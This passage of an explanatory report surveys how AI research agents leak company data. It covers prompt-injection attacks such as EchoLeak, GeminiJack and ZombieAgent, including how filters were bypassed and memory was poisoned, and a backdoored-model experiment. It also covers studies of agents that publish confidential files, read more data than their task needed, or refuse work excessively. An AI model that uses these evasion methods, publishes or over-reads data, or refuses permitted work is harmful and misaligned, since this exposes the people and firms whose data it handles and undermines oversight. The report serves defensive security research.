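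Models from the same developer tended to have similar rates, though xAI's differed widely. Rall and colleagues think training is the main reason. OpenAI trains its models on examples of conflicting instructions to teach them to prioritize the user's words over whatever a tool returns. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment didn't test it because the researchers could not compare the same model with and without the training.

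The original, undisguised instructions succeeded in more than 12% of attempts across all the models, a higher rate than any disguised version. Several of the most effective wordings had been public since at least 2023, so their success against 2025 models suggests that some developers had not trained their models to resist well-known attacks.

These rates don't translate directly into a company's risk. The test agent had no protection beyond the model's own training, and the researchers led it straight to the malicious page, which a real attacker would first have to get into the search results. Both choices make the rates higher than they would be for a well-defended product. But a real attacker can try many times, changing the page after each failure.

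A score of zero means only that a model withstood this particular list. OpenAI's models did well in the experiment, but in the same year Radware's researchers found an email that worked every time against OpenAI's deep research. The results aren't strictly comparable, because Radware attacked a different model in a different product. But Radware also adapted its instructions to the target, while Rall and colleagues used the same ones on every model.

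### EchoLeak, GeminiJack and ZombieAgent

Other researchers have made widely used AI assistants leak company data in similar ways. The table compares three of these attacks, found by Aim Security, Noma Security and Radware, which all sell security for AI systems.

| Attack and product | Way in | Way out | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | An image that the user's program loads automatically | Microsoft changed its servers in May 2025 |
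| GeminiJack, Google Gemini Enterprise | Shared document, calendar invitation or email | An image that the user's browser loads automatically | Google separated two products by November 2025 |
| ZombieAgent, ChatGPT | Email or uploaded file | Requests from OpenAI's servers | OpenAI fixed it on 16 December 2025 |

In January 2025, Aim Security found EchoLeak, a way for an outsider to steal confidential data through Copilot by sending an email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that Copilot could retrieve the email while answering an employee's later question. The email made Copilot put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. Outlook or Teams then tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

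Microsoft already had three defences against this. One filter looked for planted instructions in incoming text, another removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a list of approved sites limited where images could come from. These blocked the obvious versions of the attack, but a researcher found a way past each one. The attack email read like a normal request to a colleague, so the first filter missed it. The second filter did not recognise one way of writing a link. The list of approved sites failed because it included a Microsoft service that would pass requests on to other sites.

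GeminiJack affected Gemini Enterprise, which searches a company's mail, calendars and documents together. An administrator chooses in advance which of these sources it can reach, and it then has access to them for every employee's question. An attacker could share a document with someone at the company and wait for an ordinary search to bring it up. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that Google's repair fully separated Vertex AI Search, its search platform, from Gemini Enterprise, so that the two no longer share the same model-driven steps. This goes further than filtering certain text, but according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, Noma's research lead said Google had not disclosed the technical details, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much the repair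 covers.

ZombieAgent is an attack that gets around OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak. The fix stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses, but Radware found that an attacker could still extract data one character at a time without doing that, eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* reports. Radware told OpenAI about ZombieAgent in September 2025, the same month OpenAI marked ShadowLeak as resolved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

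Radware says ZombieAgent could also plant rules in the agent's long-term memory, which the agent would then follow each time the person used it, including in new conversations. Deleting the original email would not remove the rules. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* adds that the attack could use the victim's inbox to spread to other people.

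OpenAI took about three months to fix ZombieAgent, Microsoft about four to fix EchoLeak, and Google about five to fix GeminiJack. All three made the fixes on their own systems, so customers had nothing to install. This also meant that a customer who had known of a flaw before the fix could have done little except turn the product off or disconnect its data.

Checking an agent's answers can miss a leak, because the agent can still write a good report after sending the data elsewhere. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data after reading planted text, recorded its test agents' network traffic as well as their answers. It reports that most of the successful attacks got past safety checks on the agent's output. It also found that an attacker could split a secret across several requests to get past tools that inspect one request at a time.

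### Tampered models and shared accounts

An outsider can also corrupt the model before a company starts using it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes BACK-REVEAL, an experiment in which researchers retrained three freely available models to react to certain ordinary words. When those words came up, an agent running on one of these models looked up its stored data about the user and sent that data to an outside server while appearing to fetch information.

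The hidden behaviour appeared in over 94% of the cases where it should have. When the trigger was a combination of two or three words, it appeared by mistake in fewer than 0.3%. The models' scores on a standard test of conversation fell by less than 1%, so a company trying out such a model would probably notice nothing wrong. The researchers used invented user profiles and stole no real data. The attack works only if the attacker can retrain the model and the company then installs it and lets the agent contact unknown servers. The attack is a bigger concern for a firm that downloads a model from the internet than for one that uses ChatGPT or Copilot.

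Attackers can also use planted instructions to steal an agent's credentials. Researchers at Zenity Labs attacked AgentCore, Amazon's platform for companies that build their own agents. They made one publicly accessible agent reveal the temporary credentials it ran under, according to ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Decoder. By default, those credentials gave access to every other agent in the same Amazon account and region. The researchers could read the other agents' private conversations, copy their code and change their long-term memory.

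Under those default settings, an outsider could have used the public agent on a company's website to reach an internal agent that reads contracts, even if the company had given the public agent no confidential data and considered it harmless. The outsider would have needed prompt injection only for the first step, because the credentials would have been enough for the remaining steps.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

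In August 2025, thieves used stolen tokens on a much larger scale. The tokens belonged to Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Drift is a sales tool, not a research agent, but its maker, Salesloft, connected it to these companies' systems in the same way that research agents connect, and held access tokens for many of them. The tokens gave access to Salesforce accounts, where companies keep customer records, and in some cases to Google mailboxes.

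Intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott. Google security researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thieves used the tokens from at least 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. They took information on customers, sales prospects, users and support cases. The tokens were valid, so the thieves got in without exploiting a flaw in Salesforce itself.

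Larsen and colleagues think the thieves mainly wanted credentials. After exporting the data, the thieves searched it for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud service and tokens for Snowflake, a company that stores business data. A support case can easily contain these, for example when a customer pastes a password into a message to explain a fault. The theft could therefore lead to break-ins at systems that were never connected to Drift.

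Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August. In an alert that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not say that anyone had stolen tokens, Krebs on Security (2025) reports. Google published its warning on 26 August, when Salesloft was saying that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Two days later, Google found that the thieves had also used Drift's email connector on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. It then advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored with Drift as possibly stolen.

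Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though this is not a count of confirmed thefts. Google has a commercial interest because it owns Mandiant, which sells investigations of break-ins and was hired by Salesloft for this one. But Salesloft itself confirmed the central claim that the tokens were stolen.

The thieves needed a store of tokens and a way into it, and they never had to deceive Drift's chatbot or understand its model. The same would have been true if Drift had been a research agent. A research agent's tokens would often open more, because people connect it to mailboxes, file stores and code as well as customer records. How much more depends on the permissions behind each token. For example, the thieves could reach only the Google mailboxes that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not others at the same company.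 This limit protects very little if 400 employees each connect their own mailbox to a research agent.

A large AI provider may guard its tokens better than Salesloft did. But companies also connect agents through smaller firms, and the next case began at one of them.

### Context.ai and Vercel

Context.ai launched an "AI Office Suite" for consumers in June 2025, with agents that made presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in other applications. The suite was closer to a research agent than Drift was, since its agents worked on users' own documents and accounts.

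An employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other businesses, signed up for Context.ai with a work account and chose "Allow All" when asked for permissions, although Vercel itself was not a customer. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), Vercel's own settings let the employee grant this broad access to the company's Google Workspace, which holds its mail and files.

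The break-in at Context.ai began in about February 2026 with password-stealing malware, according to Trend Micro, which sells security software. Context.ai discovered an intruder in its cloud systems in March, hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, and told one customer that it had been affected. It also shut down the consumer product. It concluded only in April, after hearing from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens as well. The shutdown did not solve that problem, because a stolen token can keep working until someone cancels it at the service it gives access to.

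The intruder used the access to take over the employee's Google account and, through it, their Vercel account. Vercel (2026) says the intruder then moved through its internal systems and read settings that customers had stored there. These settings, which Vercel calls "non-sensitive" because customers had not marked them as sensitive, could include database passwords and keys to other services. Vercel advised customers to replace them. It first identified a "limited subset" of affected customers and later found a small number of other affected accounts. It closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

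Vercel says the incident started at Context.ai, whose compromised connection may have affected hundreds of users at many organisations. Context.ai attributes it partly to the permissions that Vercel allowed. Both are probably right. The thief needed Context.ai's token, but the token was valuable only because of the permissions the employee had been able to approve.

Vercel's customers had even less control. A small business whose database password was among the stored settings had never heard of the employee's AI tool and could not have refused it access.

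### Demonstrations and confirmed thefts

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone stealing a company's data by hijacking its research agent. ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent and EchoLeak were researchers' tests. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to take data from a working product, but their timeline records no evidence that anyone had used it against real victims before Microsoft fixed it. The OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) classifies GeminiJack as a hazard, meaning it could plausibly have caused harm, because researchers found the flaw and Google fixed it before any reported harm.

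*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July 2026. One target was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.

Attackers have also started planting instructions for AI agents on live web pages, according to spring 2026 reports from researchers at Google and at Forcepoint, which sells data security software. *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, 2026) lists data theft among the results. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. Planted text is good evidence that someone wants to hijack agents, but to confirm a theft, investigators would also need to identify a victim and establish that the data reached the attacker.

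The Spanish data protection agency is investigating a reported breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and reached personal data (Townsend, 2026, *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*). In this case, the agent seems to have carried out the break-in, and nothing suggests that it was a research agent belonging to the victim.

The lack of confirmed thefts through hijacked research agents is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. The Drift thieves deleted records of their queries, but Salesforce's logs survived, and companies could check them for activity under Drift's name. A company attacked through ShadowLeak would have had no such trail on its own network. Its mail system would have shown the research agent reading mail, as the employee had asked. OpenAI might have found the outgoing request in its records if it had kept them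 and known what to look for. Thefts using stolen tokens may therefore make up a larger share of known thefts than of all thefts, because companies can detect them more easily.

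## What an agent's web searches reveal

An agent can give away a secret through its web searches, even if nobody has hijacked it or stolen a token, because a query can contain or hint at what the agent has just read in a company file. Microsoft documents a harmless case in which an employee asks Copilot who their manager is and what public information exists about that person. Copilot finds the manager's name in the company's data and sends it to Bing. The employee never typed the name, so the question alone doesn't show what will leave the company.

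### Who sees the queries

A search provider sees all of an agent's queries because it has to answer them. A proxy that relays or logs the agent's traffic can see them too, and so can some browser extensions. Luo and colleagues found that only two of their 34 studies examined observers of this kind, who watch queries or traffic without interfering.

Contracts limit what some providers may do with the queries. Microsoft, for example, promises not to share Copilot's queries outside the company or use them to build advertising profiles. But such a promise binds only the company that makes it, and text can end up where nobody intended. In late 2025, consultant Jason Packer noticed entries resembling ChatGPT prompts in Google Search Console, which shows website owners which searches brought up their sites, according to heise online's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console*.

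Packer and another consultant, Slobodan Manić, concluded that some ChatGPT sessions had passed users' prompts to Google Search, TechSpot reports. The leaked queries began with the address of an OpenAI page. Google split this address into search words, and the owners of sites that ranked highly for those words could see the queries in their dashboards. OpenAI did not directly confirm this explanation but said it had fixed an error. According to Slashdot's *Did ChatGPT Conversations Leak... Into Google Search Console Results?*, the company said the error affected only a small number of queries but declined to be more precise.

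### Three queries and a growth figure

Gurung and colleagues published the *MosaicLeaks* tests in May 2026 to measure how much an observer can learn from an agent's queries alone. Their main example involves Lee's Market, the fictional supermarket chain from DRBench. The agent's first two web queries are about how much the company's online traffic grew in 2020. The agent finds the answer, 15%, in a company file, then searches the web again to answer a different question that depends on this figure. An observer who sees all three queries can work out that Lee's Market's online traffic grew by 15% in 2020.

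No single query contains this information, so a filter that checks queries one at a time could let all of them through. This is the mosaic effect again, but here the observer, not the agent, combines the pieces, without seeing a document or a report. The worry is older than AI. Gurung and colleagues cite a 2005 law review article by David Pozen on national security and the US Freedom of Information Act.

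The agent could have avoided the leak. The growth figure was only in the company's files, so the two web searches for it leaked information and could not have found the figure. It could also have left the number out of its third query and looked for it in the pages that came back.

### The 1,001 chained tasks

Most DRBench questions don't test this well, because an agent can search the web and the company's files separately. Gurung and colleagues therefore built chains of two to seven questions, in which each answer helps identify what to look for next. After the question about Lee's Market's growth, for example, a chain might ask in which year Instagram's share of content was 15%. The company files come from DRBench, and the web pages come from a fixed collection, so every agent searches the same material. The researchers generated 2,784 chains and kept 1,001 after a model and then two of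 the researchers checked them. Of these, 790 require both company files and web pages.

The researchers chose questions that make leaks likely. For each link between two documents, they had a model write a few trial queries, and they rejected the question if none of the queries contained the linking detail. The leakage rates therefore apply to questions that tend to cause leaks, and agents probably leak less often during ordinary business research.

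The observer is StepFun-3.5-Flash, a language model that receives the web queries from one task in order and nothing else. It tries to work out three things, from least to most serious:

- **Intent:** which questions the agent is researching.
- **Answers:** the answers to specific private questions about the company's files. The observer receives these questions, which makes its job easier.
- **Unprompted claims:** true statements about the company that the observer produces without seeing any questions.

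In a separate step, the same model checks the guesses against a list of private facts. The main measure, privacy leakage, is the share of tasks in which the observer gets at least one answer or claim fully or partly right. Guessing only the intent doesn't count.

### Asking the agent to be careful

The researchers tested six existing models, with and without an added instruction that explained the risk and discouraged queries that could reveal confidential information. A task counts as solved only if the agent answers every question in the chain correctly.

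| Model | Tasks solved | Solved with instruction | Privacy leakage | Leakage with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 63.6% | 60.8% | 9.7% | 1.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 42.9% | 34.8% |
| StepFun-3.5-Flash | 51.4% | 51.6% | 39.6% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.7% | 44.5% | 34.0% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.4% | 50.1% | 33.4% | 27.2% |
| Chroma Context-1 | 15.2% | 25.6% | 19.1% | 17.9% |

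The instruction worked well for Gemma4-31B and had no effect on StepFun, while the other models still leaked information in at least 17.9% of tasks. It seems to have worked mainly by making agents search the web less, rather than by making their queries reveal less.

In the table, Gemma4-31B solved the most tasks and leaked the least, so an agent can be good at research without leaking much. This doesn't quite support Luo and colleagues' summary of the tests, which is that better agents leak more because they put more context into their queries.

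### Training for success and for privacy

Training an agent only to solve tasks can make its web searches more revealing. Gurung and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They rewarded both for finding and choosing the right documents, but also penalized one when its queries were revealing.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Tasks solved | Privacy leakage | Intent | Answers | Unprompted claims | Web queries per task |
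|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% | 51.1% | 18.7% | 11.7% | 3.8 |
| Trained for success | 59.3% | 51.8% | 63.5% | 28.5% | 17.1% | 7.4 |
| Trained for success and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 24.2% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 5.1 |

(The columns for answers and unprompted claims count only full matches, so privacy leakage can be higher than the two combined.)

The version trained for success sent almost twice as many web queries as the original, which gave the observer more queries to analyze. The privacy-trained version also searched more than the original, but it named the company in only 16.8% of its queries, compared with 42.9% for the original, and included a percentage in 5.3%, compared with 17.3%. In one task, the agent had to find a security firm that had reported about 20% of newly observed web domains as malicious. The original model put the 20% in its query. The privacy-trained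 model searched for firms that monitor new domains and flag malicious ones, and it still found the right page.

The researchers tested the models on a company that was not in the training tasks, so the models can't simply have learned to avoid particular names. They got similar results with two other small models, Gemma-3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. After training for success alone, leakage was 18.8% for Gemma and 43.9% for OLMo. With privacy training, it was 3.7% and 9.0%. The original Gemma-3-4B leaked in only 0.7% of tasks, but it hardly searched the web and solved just 7.4% of them.

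The trained models have at most seven billion parameters, and each version comes from a single training run. It is unknown whether the method works as well on the much larger models behind commercial research agents. Luo and colleagues describe the method as the only defence so far that trains research agents to keep their queries private.

### How the penalty works

An agent usually sends several web queries at once. After each batch, a second trained model, the classifier, estimates the probability *P* that a set of queries reveals something private. The training method calculates two costs from these estimates:

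direct cost = max(0, *P*(new batch) − 0.5)

mosaic cost = max(0, *P*(all batches) − max(*P*(earlier batches), 0.5))

"All batches" means the new batch and all earlier ones since the start of the previous question in the chain. With the threshold of 0.5, queries are penalized only when the classifier's estimated probability of a leak is above 50%. The agent receives the larger of the two penalties.

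Suppose a new batch scores 0.3 alone, the earlier batches score 0.4, and all of them together score 0.8. The direct cost is zero because 0.3 is below the threshold of 0.5. The mosaic cost is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the agent loses 0.3. A method that scored only the new batch would have deducted nothing, even though adding this batch raised the combined score from 0.4 to 0.8. If the earlier batches had already scored 0.7, the mosaic cost would be only 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, because the new batch would have added little.

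The direct penalty matters when a leak has already happened. If the earlier batches score 0.8 and the agent sends another batch that scores 0.8 alone, the total may not rise. The mosaic penalty is then zero, but the direct penalty is 0.3, so the agent is still penalized for repeating a secret. Leakage was 15.1% with the direct penalty alone and 14.5% when the agent was penalized only for what a combination of batches revealed beyond its parts. With the full penalty, it was 6.5%.

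The penalty is small next to the reward for good research. An agent receives 1.25 for a search that finds the right document, or 0.95 after a penalty of 0.3 if the search is revealing. The agent does best by finding the document discreetly, but a revealing search that succeeds still scores higher than a discreet one that fails. The classifier also makes mistakes. In tests, it caught 76.3% of the leaking sets of queries, and 62.5% of the sets it flagged were leaks according to StepFun.

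### Removing names and figures

A company that can't retrain its agent's model may still be able to edit search queries before the agent sends them. Gurung and colleagues tried two filters based on software that recognizes names, dates, percentages and similar items. The narrower filter removed the company's name and any recognized items that the agent had seen in company files. On the original Qwen3-4B, it cut leakage from 34.0% to 11.6% and left the share of solved tasks almost unchanged, at 48.8%. The broader filter removed every recognized item. Leakage fell to 3.8%, but the model solved only 42.5% of tasks, presumably because many searches need a name or a date.

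For the privacy-trained model, the narrower filter lowered leakage to 2.0% with 57.5% of tasks solved, and the broader one lowered it to 1.1% with 52.6% solved. The narrower filter looks like a good tradeoff even without privacy training, but it is less effective at hiding what the agent is working on. When it was applied to the version trained for success, the observer could still identify the research questions in 36.6% of tasks. For example, a query about "supplier quality problems before an acquisition" contains no name or number to remove.

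*PromptPET* (2026) applies a similar idea to what users type. It removes, generalizes or replaces details in a prompt before the prompt reaches an AI agent. This could protect a user who includes too much in a question, but it would not have helped Lee's Market, because the agent found the 15% by itself.

### A stronger observer

StepFun wrote the list of private facts, labelled the examples for training the classifier, and acted as both observer and judge. The privacy-trained model might therefore have learned to evade detection by StepFun in particular. To check this, Gurung and colleagues gave the queries from 100 tasks to Claude Opus 4.7, which was not used in the training.

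| Version of Qwen3-4B | Leakage, StepFun | Leakage, Opus 4.7 | Intent, StepFun | Intent, Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.3% | 52.0% | 51.3% | 96.3% |
| Trained for success | 49.7% | 75.7% | 71.0% | 99.0% |
| Trained for success and privacy | 7.3% | 14.3% | 19.0% | 75.7% |

Measured leakage from the privacy-trained model was about twice as high with Opus as with StepFun, but the three versions ranked in the same order. So the training seems to have taught the model something general about hiding private facts.

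The results for intent are worse. By Opus's ratings, an observer could tell what the privacy-trained agent was researching in about three-quarters of the tasks. This may not matter much to a supermarket that wants to hide its growth rate, but a company planning a secret takeover needs to hide the subject of its research. The intent figures are the least certain, because the two models agreed less about intent than about any other measure and no person checked their judgments. Since Opus was both observer and judge, it may have guessed better, graded more generously, or both.

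The observer in the test has an unusually clear view because it sees every query from one task, in order, with no other traffic mixed in. A real search provider might receive the queries of 500 employees from one address, and a proxy might see only some of the queries. But a real observer could also watch a company for months. The private facts come from only three invented companies, and the test counts trivial and serious facts equally.

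### What the list of visited sites reveals

An observer who can't read an agent's queries can still learn something from the websites it visits. Most web traffic is encrypted, but an internet provider can usually see the domain (the main part of a site's address), the time of each visit and the amount of data transferred. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such an observer could work out from this information alone.

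The risk applies mainly to agents that run on a company's own computers, because their traffic passes through the company's internet connection. When ChatGPT does the research, OpenAI's servers visit the websites, so the company's internet provider doesn't see which ones. A company that runs its own agent to avoid sending files to an AI provider may therefore reveal what it is researching to its internet provider.

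A research agent's browsing reveals more than a person's because the agent visits so many sites so quickly. The agents in the study typically visited between 70 and 140 domains per question. The researchers gave a language model the list of domains, along with a few examples from other questions, and asked it to guess what the user had asked. GPT-4 then scored each guess from 0 to 1 for how well it matched the original prompt. The average was 0.77 for the kind of task and 0.74 for the kind of source, but only 0.52 for the specific subject. The researchers say the attack recovers over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in users' prompts, which doesn't mean that it reconstructed 73% of the prompts.

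The researchers would count "How do work visas differ across southern Europe?" as a successful guess for a question comparing Italy's and Spain's visas for digital nomads, since both questions would lead an agent to similar sites. An observer might therefore learn that a company is studying takeovers in the chip industry without learning which company is the target, unless the target's website is on the list. The scores come from only 20 test questions, and on another set the first two averages were around 0.6.

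An observer can learn more by watching for longer. In a simulated week of research by invented users, the researchers inferred up to 19 of 32 personal characteristics with high accuracy, including employment status and type of health insurance. Some scores may overstate how much the browsing revealed. For example, a guess that someone is not a military veteran is usually right even without browsing data.

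Jeong and colleagues tested two defences. The first was to research a decoy question at the same time, so that the observer saw a mixture of sites. The decoy stayed in the same broad field but asked about something else, such as Italian cuisine when the real question was about Swahili food. One decoy lowered the observer's score for the kind of task from 0.77 to 0.61, and five lowered it to 0.57, but each decoy requires another research run. The second defence was to visit fewer sites. Keeping only 10% of the domains also lowered the observer's score to 0.61, while the quality of the reports, as scored by a language model, hardly changed. Many of the visits had apparently increased exposure without improving the reports. A virtual private network (VPN) hides the domains from the internet provider, but the VPN company can then see them instead.

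### What websites learn from clicks

Websites see more than an internet provider does, because they record what a visitor types and clicks. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) studied this on Amazon and eBay with agents that shop for their users. Each of 180 tasks was run with every combination of two kinds of agent software and three OpenAI models, for 1,080 runs in total. The tasks mixed useful information with details the shop didn't need. In one, an agent shopping for cheap glucose test strips was told that the user has type 2 diabetes, which is relevant, and is divorced, which isn't.

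An agent can disclose the divorce by typing it into the search box or by clicking on a filter or product for divorced people. With GPT-4o and one of the two kinds of software, the researchers counted 905 direct disclosures through actions on Amazon and 182 through typed text, which is the basis for their finding that behaviour reveals five times as much as text. But the ratio depends heavily on the site. With the same model and software on eBay, they counted 28 disclosures through actions and 58 through text. A language model that already knew the user's private details did the counting, so it may have recognized hints that a shop would miss.

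In a small test with 13 invented users, telling the agent not to use irrelevant information raised the rate of disclosures from 58.9 to 86.0 per 100 actions, perhaps because the warning drew the model's attention to that information. Removing the irrelevant information before the agent started worked better. In the best case, this also raised the share of successful tasks from 82.1% to 100%, though the share fell slightly in one of the other combinations. The test used shopping agents running on models from 2024 and 2025, but a research agent that compares suppliers on their websites also leaves a record of its searches and clicks.

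A website can also arrange its links so that an agent's choices reveal more. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, found that a site could infer much of an agent's private question from the links it opened. Existing defences barely helped because the agent never sent any private text. It worked much better for the agent to fetch the same set of pages whatever the question and choose among them privately, and this needed no extra work from the language model.

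## Agents that disclose or read too much without an attacker

An agent can also expose data while trying to finish its task, even if nobody hijacks it, steals its token or watches its searches. It may publish information it should have withheld, open files it didn't need, or break into systems outside its task.

### Publishing confidential material

In November 2026, Cyberhaven reported that AI agents had disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 simulated business tasks. Cyberhaven sells data security software, though it left its own product for agents out of the test. According to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026), the agents had to write and publish a report on six months of a product's performance. They could read internal documents containing the relevant figures, including board papers and customer data that the researchers had identified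 as confidential. The Taiwanese news service 商傳媒's *資安研究曝 AI Agent 執勤漏洞 近九成測試恐洩露機密* (2026) reports that the five models included Claude, GPT-6.1 and Kimi K3, and that the agents were explicitly told to maintain confidentiality.

Three of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. These three disclosed confidential information in 57 of their 60 runs, so the other two must have done so in 30 of 40. In 16 of their runs, the open-weight models made entire confidential files public. In other runs, agents copied information from a confidential file into the new report. Software that looks for marked files leaving the company could easily miss this, because the report is a new file without the mark.

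The agents often recognised during the task that the material was confidential and published it anyway, so better labels would not have solved the problem. Asking a person for permission could have, but in 69 of the 87 runs with a disclosure, the agent never raised the material with the user, and in 54 it published before the user had replied to anything. In the 18 runs where the agent did raise it, a more careful user might have prevented the leak, but the researchers had programmed the simulated user to tell agents to use their own judgment.

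The 87% figure comes from one task at one invented company, and the task required the agent to publish something. An agent that only returns a report to the person who asked for it can't make this mistake on its own. The count seems sound. Software classified the results, and people who checked 29 runs confirmed that confidential information had become public in all of them, though they agreed with the software's exact classification in only 26.

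Coding agents have made a similar mistake at real companies. Glow found 13,000 internal images, including billing records, in public GitHub repositories, where they had ended up during AI-assisted code reviews (The Hacker News, *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub*, 2026). The images came from 343 firms and also showed customer records and unreleased features (Corvin, *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, 2026). A screenshot is a natural way to show a colleague that a change works, but it also captures any customer data on the screen.

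Government testers got milder results than Cyberhaven. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a joint exercise with its Korean counterpart, in which agents did common jobs that required access to sensitive data. In some scenarios, the agent had to read sensitive information and remove it before sharing the rest. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that people reviewed a tenth of the runs and found that agents generally performed well and were careful with passwords and access keys.

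The agents in that exercise tended to leak confidential information when a simulated user kept pressing them, for example about suppliers, or when it was less obvious what was sensitive. In one scenario, an agent had to refer a customer's refund request to a supervisor because of an internal risk flag. Unlike a password, which is secret from almost everyone, a risk flag is secret mainly from the customer it concerns, so the agent has to consider who will read its message as well as what the message contains.

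*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of office tasks built around this problem. "CI" stands for contextual integrity, the idea that information can be appropriate to share in one setting and not in another. In an example from LeadDev, an agent negotiating the renewal of a software contract sensibly told the vendor about current usage and competitors' prices and products. But it also disclosed the company's negotiating tactics, its contingency budget and a planned acquisition that would increase the number of licences it needed.

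In a test described in AI Accelerator Institute's *Is your most capable AI agent also your biggest data leak*, models broke the privacy rules in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases, and those that did the tasks better tended to break the rules more often. The models in that test, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are now old. A newer benchmark from UKP Lab, a German research group, specifies which details the agent must share in each scenario and which it must not. Only Claude Opus 4.7 was both capable and careful on this benchmark. GPT-5.4 also leaked relatively little, but mainly because it refused 41.9% of the time. A company that compares agents only on leakage could therefore choose one that leaks little because it often refuses to do the work.

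### Reading more than the task needs

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, November 2026) reports that an AI coding assistant exposed live passwords during a routine code review. The assistant couldn't find a configuration file, so it read all the computer's environment variables, which are settings shared between programs and often include passwords. It had also read entire configuration files in ten separate sessions, exposing passwords for working systems and access tokens for a personnel system. The article is tagged with the name of NordLayer, a network security firm, so the account may come from a company that sells a remedy.

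The assistant admitted the leak when asked. Its explanation is weak evidence of why the leak happened, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything it has done. The record of which files it opened is better evidence. When the model runs on a provider's computers, a password is exposed as soon as the model reads it, and the company has to replace the password even if nobody has misused it.

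Several 2026 studies suggest that agents normally read or disclose too much even without an attacker. In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models access to tools containing private data in eight subject areas, and compared what each model retrieved with what the request had authorised. All seven retrieved significantly more than the request authorised. The excess depended most on how specific the request was. Giving a model more tools also increased the excess, though less than proportionally. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, made little difference.

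Zhang and colleagues think the models behave as if missing a useful fact were worse than opening an unnecessary file. This would make sense if developers judged the agents mostly by their answers. A user notices when a report leaves out an important contract, but rarely notices that the agent also read 40 irrelevant ones. If this explanation is right, broad requests such as "tell me about our suppliers", which research agents largely exist to answer, should cause more unnecessary reading than specific ones such as "find the renewal date in the Fabrikam contract".

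*PrivacyPeek* (2026) measured what ten agents read and what they later revealed separately. All ten read data outside the scope of their tasks, at rates from 6.77% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a very small model, to 51.95% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents that completed more tasks also tended to read more of this data, with a correlation of 0.82 across the ten (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). This is partly because an agent that refuses a task or gives up early doesn't open many files. Among completed tasks alone, the rate was higher for every agent.

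After each task, the researchers questioned the agent to see whether it would disclose private data. GPT-5.1 did so in 25.38% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 57.53%, although the two completed similar shares of their tasks. Developers can therefore make a capable agent less likely to disclose private data when questioned. But such an agent may still have read the data, and an attacker who hijacks the agent could try to extract that data.

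Excess reading sometimes comes from the connector rather than the model. An agent may need one customer's phone number, but the connector returns the whole record, including the payment history. Software developers know this problem from websites and phone apps, and *AgentRaft* (2026) examines how it arises in agents when a legitimate series of tool calls passes along more data than the job needs. Telling the model to be careful can't keep the payment history out of its context once the connector has returned it.

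Once an agent has the excess data, it often passes some of it on to other tools. *ToolMinimize* (2026) gave GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Llama model 20 realistic tasks and checked every tool call for private information the tool didn't need. Between 81% and 88% of calls contained at least one such item. When an instruction about privacy was added, GPT-4o did best, but over a third of its calls still contained unneeded private information. These models are old, and newer ones may do better. But a web search is also a tool call, so the same behavior could send a private detail to a search provider.

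### Test agents in other organisations' systems

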